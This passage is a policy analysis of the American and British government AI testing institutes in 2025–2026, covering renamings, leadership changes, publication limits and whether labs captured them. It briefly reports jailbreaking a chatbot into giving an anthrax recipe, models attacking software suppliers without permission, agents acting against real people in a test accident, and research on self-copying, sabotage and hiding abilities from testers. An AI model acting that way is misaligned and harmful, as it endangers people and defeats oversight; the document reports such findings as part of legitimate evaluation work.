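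The labs can less easily endorse the second statement, because it would require them to slow down this year. It might still help them a little by showing that they tolerate dissent. If it lowers the law's chances by 1 point, that reduces the gain by 0.1 months, leaving a net gain of 0.5 months. A call to stop now would reassure nobody, so its gain remains 0.1 months. In this version, the employees should choose the middle demand.

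But the mild statement might instead help the law pass, because its supporters can quote the labs' own scientists. If it raises the law's chances by 5 points, it gains another 0.5 months, for a total of 1.1, and becomes the best of the three unless the others also help the law. With the other numbers fixed, the mild statement does harm only if it lowers the law's chances by more than 6 points.

Nobody has measured this effect for the real statement, and the evidence is mixed. Sanders quoted the signers in support of a far stronger demand, which suggests they made regulation a little more likely. But OpenAI could cite its endorsement as proof of good faith while, according to a New York legislator, it was working against mandatory outside audits.

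A signer can make it hard for a company to use her signature as an argument against regulation by saying which laws she supports. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, for example, said in her comment that the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary industry commitments and that frontier AI needed binding oversight now.

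## Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain

Binding oversight of the kind Surraco wanted would need public officials who can tell whether a model is dangerous. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute to employ such people. Both institutes test models from the frontier labs, but neither can forbid a release. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

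Governments also change agencies for their own reasons, though someone who thinks AI companies have too much power may see the changes to these two institutes as regulatory capture. The institutes' history mixes four things that can look alike to outsiders.

| | What happens | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capture by industry** | The agency comes to serve the companies it tests | It goes easy on them, or they get the changes they asked for |
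| **Redirection by ministers** | Political leaders give the agency different work | Orders, a new mandate or a changed budget |
| **Removal of people** | The government dismisses particular staff | Departures that have more to do with the person than with the work |
| **Change of words to survive** | Staff or friendly ministers rename the work to protect it | The work continues, and somebody chose the new name for that reason |

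One event can fit two of these descriptions. A minister might redirect an agency because an industry asked him to, for example.

### The American institute's first new name

The American institute carried out part of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let her staff test the companies' models before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from both companies.

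Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. That month Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent recruits, expected to lose their jobs. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff did. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of the story, says that NIST asked the partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" instead.

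At the end of May, officials still planned to keep "safety" in the AI Safety Institute's new name. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), a draft press release gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities as before. But days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced its new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

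The stated aims also changed. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out the institute's aims in May 2024, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out the centre's in June 2025.

| | May 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Make AI beneficial by making it safe, with the help of science | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI secure |
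| **Risks** | AI safety in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons |
| **Companies** | Develop and spread safety practices | Be industry's main contact in government, and help it write voluntary standards |
| **Other countries** | Build a global network of safety institutes | Assess rivals' AI, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad |

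Testing continued under both mandates. FedScoop wrote that the body's main role looked more or less the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, welcomed the survival of its core mission. Paulo Carvao (2025) disagreed, arguing in a Harvard Kennedy School opinion piece that the new name marked a real shift from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and international competition.

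The mandates support Carvao's view of the body's purpose, and the word "demonstrable" could matter a great deal. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps someone break into a computer network. In 2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that people might one day lose control of AI, which many safety researchers fear most. A strict reading of the mandate would have excluded work on that risk until something went wrong. The section on other countries also committed an agency that tests companies' products to opposing foreign rules on them, which the companies would probably have wanted.

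Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidelines had been voluntary. He may have needed to sound tougher than he was. Fortune (2025) reports that he had warmly praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. He could have closed the institute but renamed it instead, perhaps so that the scientists could carry on under a name the White House would tolerate, though this is only a guess about his motives. Post-growth officials had chosen the word "wellbeing" themselves, whereas a minister chose the institute's new name and announced new aims with it.

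The centre kept its access to models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the government had renegotiated earlier agreements to match the Commerce Department's directives. According to NIST (2026), developers often gave the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it could assess their capabilities. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organisations that worked with the centre.

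### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. Burns had led the Superalignment experiment in which GPT-4 learned from a weaker model, and then worked at Anthropic. By the end of the week the department had given the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The Commerce Department's account appeared first, in the conservative *Daily Signal*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

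The *Washington Post* reported that Burns started work on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the *Post*'s anonymous sources, who said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. One said some senior White House figures had not heard about the appointment in advance. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

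These accounts are partly compatible, since a man in his first week can have started work and still be filling in forms. They differ mainly over who made the decision and why. The *Post*'s version is more convincing because it explains why a department would choose a director and replace him within days, which "a different direction" does not. But no named official has confirmed it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that Burns had "obviously" lost the job because of Anthropic, and that he had given up valuable shares in the company and moved across the country to take it. This was Ball's own interpretation, but he had no clear commercial reason to take Burns's side, since he joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, two months later.

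If the *Post* is right, the White House objected mainly to Burns's former employer, not his views on safety. Reformers can evidently lose government jobs over disputes they have no part in. The episode is also poor evidence of capture, because the usual worry is that an agency will hire from the companies it oversees, and here the government removed such a recruit. The *Post*'s sources described a political concern. A conflict of interest might have been a legitimate reason to remove Burns, since he would have had to judge his former colleagues' work, but he had already dealt with the most obvious conflict by giving up his shares.

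### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a second testing system. Companies could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though an earlier draft reportedly proposed 90. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency would test the models' hacking abilities using a classified method. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

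A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI could still test models privately. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave another group work that the centre was already doing.

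This was partly a contest over who would control AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Fall and Cairncross holding separate technical meetings in Washington that month, while Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent clashed over how the government should respond to AI. Colignon's reading of the TVA fits these events well. The centre lost influence because officials above it were competing, and it had no director of Harcourt Morgan's standing to defend it.

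On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and did not attack the order. He argued that published findings help other researchers, that the leading American labs trusted the centre, and that it had exposed serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. These arguments concern American competitiveness and fit the 2025 mandate much better than the 2024 one. A senator from the president's own party could use the new mandate's language to defend the centre.

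The halt was less complete than the first reports suggested. NIST lists assessments published after the order for three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 assessment was a joint project with the British institute. NIST also lists new guidance on handling accidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out particular tasks.

Since the 2025 renaming, all the assessments of particular models on that list have been of Chinese ones, although some compare them with American models. The centre was also testing American models, but even before June it had apparently told the public little about the ones most Americans use. This suits American companies, because their rivals' flaws become public while their own mostly stay private. It also suits the government, which regards AI as a race with China and specifically requested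 evaluations of Chinese models in Trump's 2025 AI plan. The publications therefore fit capture by the companies and redirection by the government equally well, which is Kwak's identification problem again.

### Chris Fall's departure and the end of 2026

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months in the job, on the same day that OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. Nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). In April, though, the department had announced Fall simply as the next director and said he had the leadership the centre needed. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks.

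In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to explain reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. Khanna (2026) also asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why its latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The president's own plan had called for that research, so its omission counts against the view that the centre had merely become a tool of competition with China. The reports Khanna cites about Fall conflict with the Commerce Department's account, and the public evidence does not settle which is right.

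By early November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the whole federal government has adopted the term. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how people see AI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming reveals almost nothing about the government's plans for the centre.

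ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, gives a more worrying account of the centre's independence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared officials would alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and still had no permanent director. The story also overstates its case in saying the centre had stopped publishing its research, given the guidance on NIST's list.

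Later that month Cairncross lost his job too. According to *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026), a White House official said Cairncross had lacked strong enough credentials in cybersecurity. Officials did not cite the order to stop publishing as a reason.

Political leaders made most of the changes to the American centre. They rewrote its mandate, assigned a rival system to other agencies, restricted its reports and drew its staff towards the White House. They could do this quickly because the executive branch had created the centre, and a new secretary could remake it with a press release. The White House also appears to have removed one director because of where he had worked.

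The evidence that the centre itself was captured is weaker. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI just before the June order and later asked policymakers to give the centre more money. These requests don't prove that OpenAI was acting in the public interest, since a company might prefer a friendly federal tester to the compulsory audits that some states wanted. But if OpenAI had controlled the centre, it would presumably have wanted to prevent the cuts in the centre's influence.

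The companies could have influenced the White House instead. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact and did not say how the government would check on them. This was very light oversight, but the same administration had put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which led the company to take them down. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that by September he was saying Anthropic was "back on the right side". Access to officials mattered, but the government was willing to seriously harm a leading lab.

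### What the British institute does

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast their technology was advancing. The companies the institute would test had thus helped persuade the government to create it.

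By May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. One team, led by Xander Davies, attacks models to find their weaknesses. In one test, a chatbot refused to list what someone would need to make anthrax. The researchers then used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The team also got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. It tells companies what it finds so that they can strengthen their models, and says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

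Other researchers at the institute measure what models can do. In spring 2026 they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network far faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would usually need. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from the public. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

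### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he said its work "won't change", while his department said it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also announced a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Sunak had promised that the institute would study everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

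Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned" about the change. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and said it was unclear whether anyone in government would now deal with such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

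Publications from the institute, known as AISI, show that much of its work continued after the renaming. Within weeks it had described its research on loss of control, and in April it released tests of whether a model can copy itself and spread. It has since studied whether models would sabotage safety research or hide their abilities from testers. With partners, it put together £27 million for alignment research and funded 60 projects. The institute, whose technical team had only just passed 30 researchers in May 2024, kept growing after the renaming.

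Some research on society continued, including studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how they change people's opinions, but none of the titles on the list is about bias against particular groups. Ministers kept the part of the institute that safety researchers cared about most and dropped a subject that mattered more to AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers there could therefore truthfully say that their own work had not changed.

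The word "security" may have been chosen to protect the institute. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had called for less regulation of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. A name associated with espionage and crime was less likely than one associated with caution to annoy Washington or a British government eager for growth. This explanation fits the continuing research and Kyle's promise, though he presented the change as a matter of priorities. The British renaming, unlike the American one, did not come with a duty to promote innovation or resist foreign regulation.

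### Can it be independent of the labs?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, responded on the day of the renaming. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the renamed institute would examine the risks of using AI for defence, but warned that superficial checks could give unsafe systems official approval before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

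AISI is exposed to pressure from AI companies because it has no power to demand access. Its staff do not learn how companies train their best models. Britain also has agreements or partnerships with several of these companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft on testing. If AISI published something a company disliked, the company could delay sharing its next model. The Office of Thrift Supervision similarly depended on banks for fees, whereas British taxpayers pay AISI's staff.

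The government has a commercial interest too. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A separate government unit had negotiated the memorandum, which was not a contract to approve Anthropic's models. But the department responsible for examining Claude now also hoped to use it, and a very damaging report could have embarrassed both the government and Anthropic. This overlap justifies scrutiny, though it does not show that the institute softened any finding.

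AISI recruits from OpenAI and Google as well as universities and the intelligence services. It pays staff below the most senior level up to £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value has since risen more than two-hundredfold. Britain allowed Hogarth to lead its institute after he sold his stake, but in the United States Burns lasted only four days despite giving up his shares.

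These sacrifices are evidence that the recruits care about the work, but Kwak's theory of cultural capture does not depend on greed. Researchers who share friends and a professional background with lab staff may find the labs' assumptions natural. Some recruits call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, and the labs are obvious places to go next. But familiarity does not always produce sympathy, as Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute as chief scientist, and he rejected the labs' claim to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

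The institute's published findings are the best evidence against capture. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. It also disclosed an accident in one of its own routine cyber tests, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind the agents, had acted this way. A captured agency would have had strong reason to omit the model's name, and an agency concerned only with its own reputation might not have disclosed the accident.

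Khlaaf's warning has therefore not obviously come true, since the institute has hardly found the labs faultless. However, outsiders can check only part of its record, because it shares much of its research only with selected companies and government agencies. Much of this secrecy is sensible, since detailed instructions for getting a weapon recipe out of a chatbot would help people who want to do harm. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the institute is withholding its most embarrassing findings.

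On the public evidence, British ministers narrowed the institute's scope and gave it a politically safer name, but there is no sign that they purged its staff. The case that the labs have captured it rests more on its dependence on them than on anything it has done for them. Its greatest weakness is that it can only advise. In November 2024 Kyle promised a law to make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding, but by May 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power. If it found a model too dangerous to release, it could tell the company and the government, but the company could still release the model.
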